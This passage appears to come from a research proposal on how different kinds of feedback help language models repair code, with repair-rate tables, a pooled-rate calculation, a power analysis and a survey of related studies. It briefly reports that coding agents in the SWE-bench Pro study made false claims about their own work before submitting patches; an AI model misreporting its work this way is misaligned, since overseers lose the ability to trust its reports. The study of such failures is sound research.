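| Premise | Verdict | 15% | −5 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 10 |
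| Premise | Failing tests | 40% | +20 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 |
| Premise | Shuffled explanation | 35% | +15 | 21 of 35 (60%) | 14 |
| Premise | Naming | 50% | +30 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 |
| Premise | Supplying | 85% | +65 | 5 of 85 (6%) | 80 |

The shown tests alone overstate how much naming a wrong premise helps. A study that pooled the two kinds of fault and ran only those tests would report that naming the fault raised the repair rate from 35% to 65%. Separating the faults would not correct this, because naming raises the rate by 30 points for each. But of the 50 programs that pass the shown tests after a premise fault is named, 30 fail the held-out tests. Only 20 pass both, compared with 16 for resampling, so naming the premise achieves very little.

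Held-out tests alone would not be enough if the study still pooled the faults. Suppose that 90% of failures are structural, as they might be on a benchmark with very clear task descriptions. The share of failures that naming repairs, counting both sets of tests, is then

0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 20% = 70.4%

The pooled result is over 70%, although four out of five premise faults remain.

One hundred programs would be enough to show that supplying the premise beats naming it by 60 percentage points, but not to detect a 4-point difference between naming it and resampling. Suppose naming succeeds on 12 of the 100 programs where resampling fails, and resampling succeeds on 8 where naming fails. The exact McNemar test then gives p ≈ 0.50. If the two methods still disagreed on 20% of programs in a larger sample, researchers would need nearly 1,000 programs with premise faults to have an 80% chance of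 detecting a true 4-point difference. They could reduce the noise by generating several programs per condition, but they would still need many different premises.

The model's answers in step 4 would test the theoretical prediction that naming helps mainly when the model already knows the right premise.

### Which parts of the design already exist

Several published experiments cover parts of this design.

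| Study | Feedback compared | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Verma | Resampling, verdict, failing tests, the model's own diagnosis | The model's own, not sorted |
| İşcan | Resampling, failing tests, placebo | The model's own, not sorted |
| Chen and colleagues | Matching and shuffled explanations | The model's own, not sorted by premise |
| Dai and colleagues | Verdict, failing tests, comments with and without the solution | Mostly from other sources, not sorted |
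| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | None, verdict, naming, supplying | Planted in chat answers |
| Sun and colleagues | Raw errors, with and without retrieved facts | The model's own, not sorted |
| Wang and colleagues (SWE-bench Pro) | Supplying only | False claims by the agents themselves |

No study in the table reports separate results for structural faults under any kind of feedback. For premise faults in code, the study by Wang and colleagues is the closest match to the supplying condition, but it had no control group. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared naming with supplying directly, but they used planted errors and didn't run any code. None of the seven studies makes that comparison on false premises that a model itself introduced into a program. Other studies may have, since the table covers only part of a large literature.

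A first test could use 182 messages from Wang and colleagues, each of which corrects a false claim just before an agent submits its patch. Removing the correction from each message would leave feedback that only names the wrong premise. Replaying the same runs with no message, the shortened message and the full message would then compare the three most important conditions. The official tests sometimes missed the behaviour that an agent had just fixed, so each claim would also need its own held-out tests.
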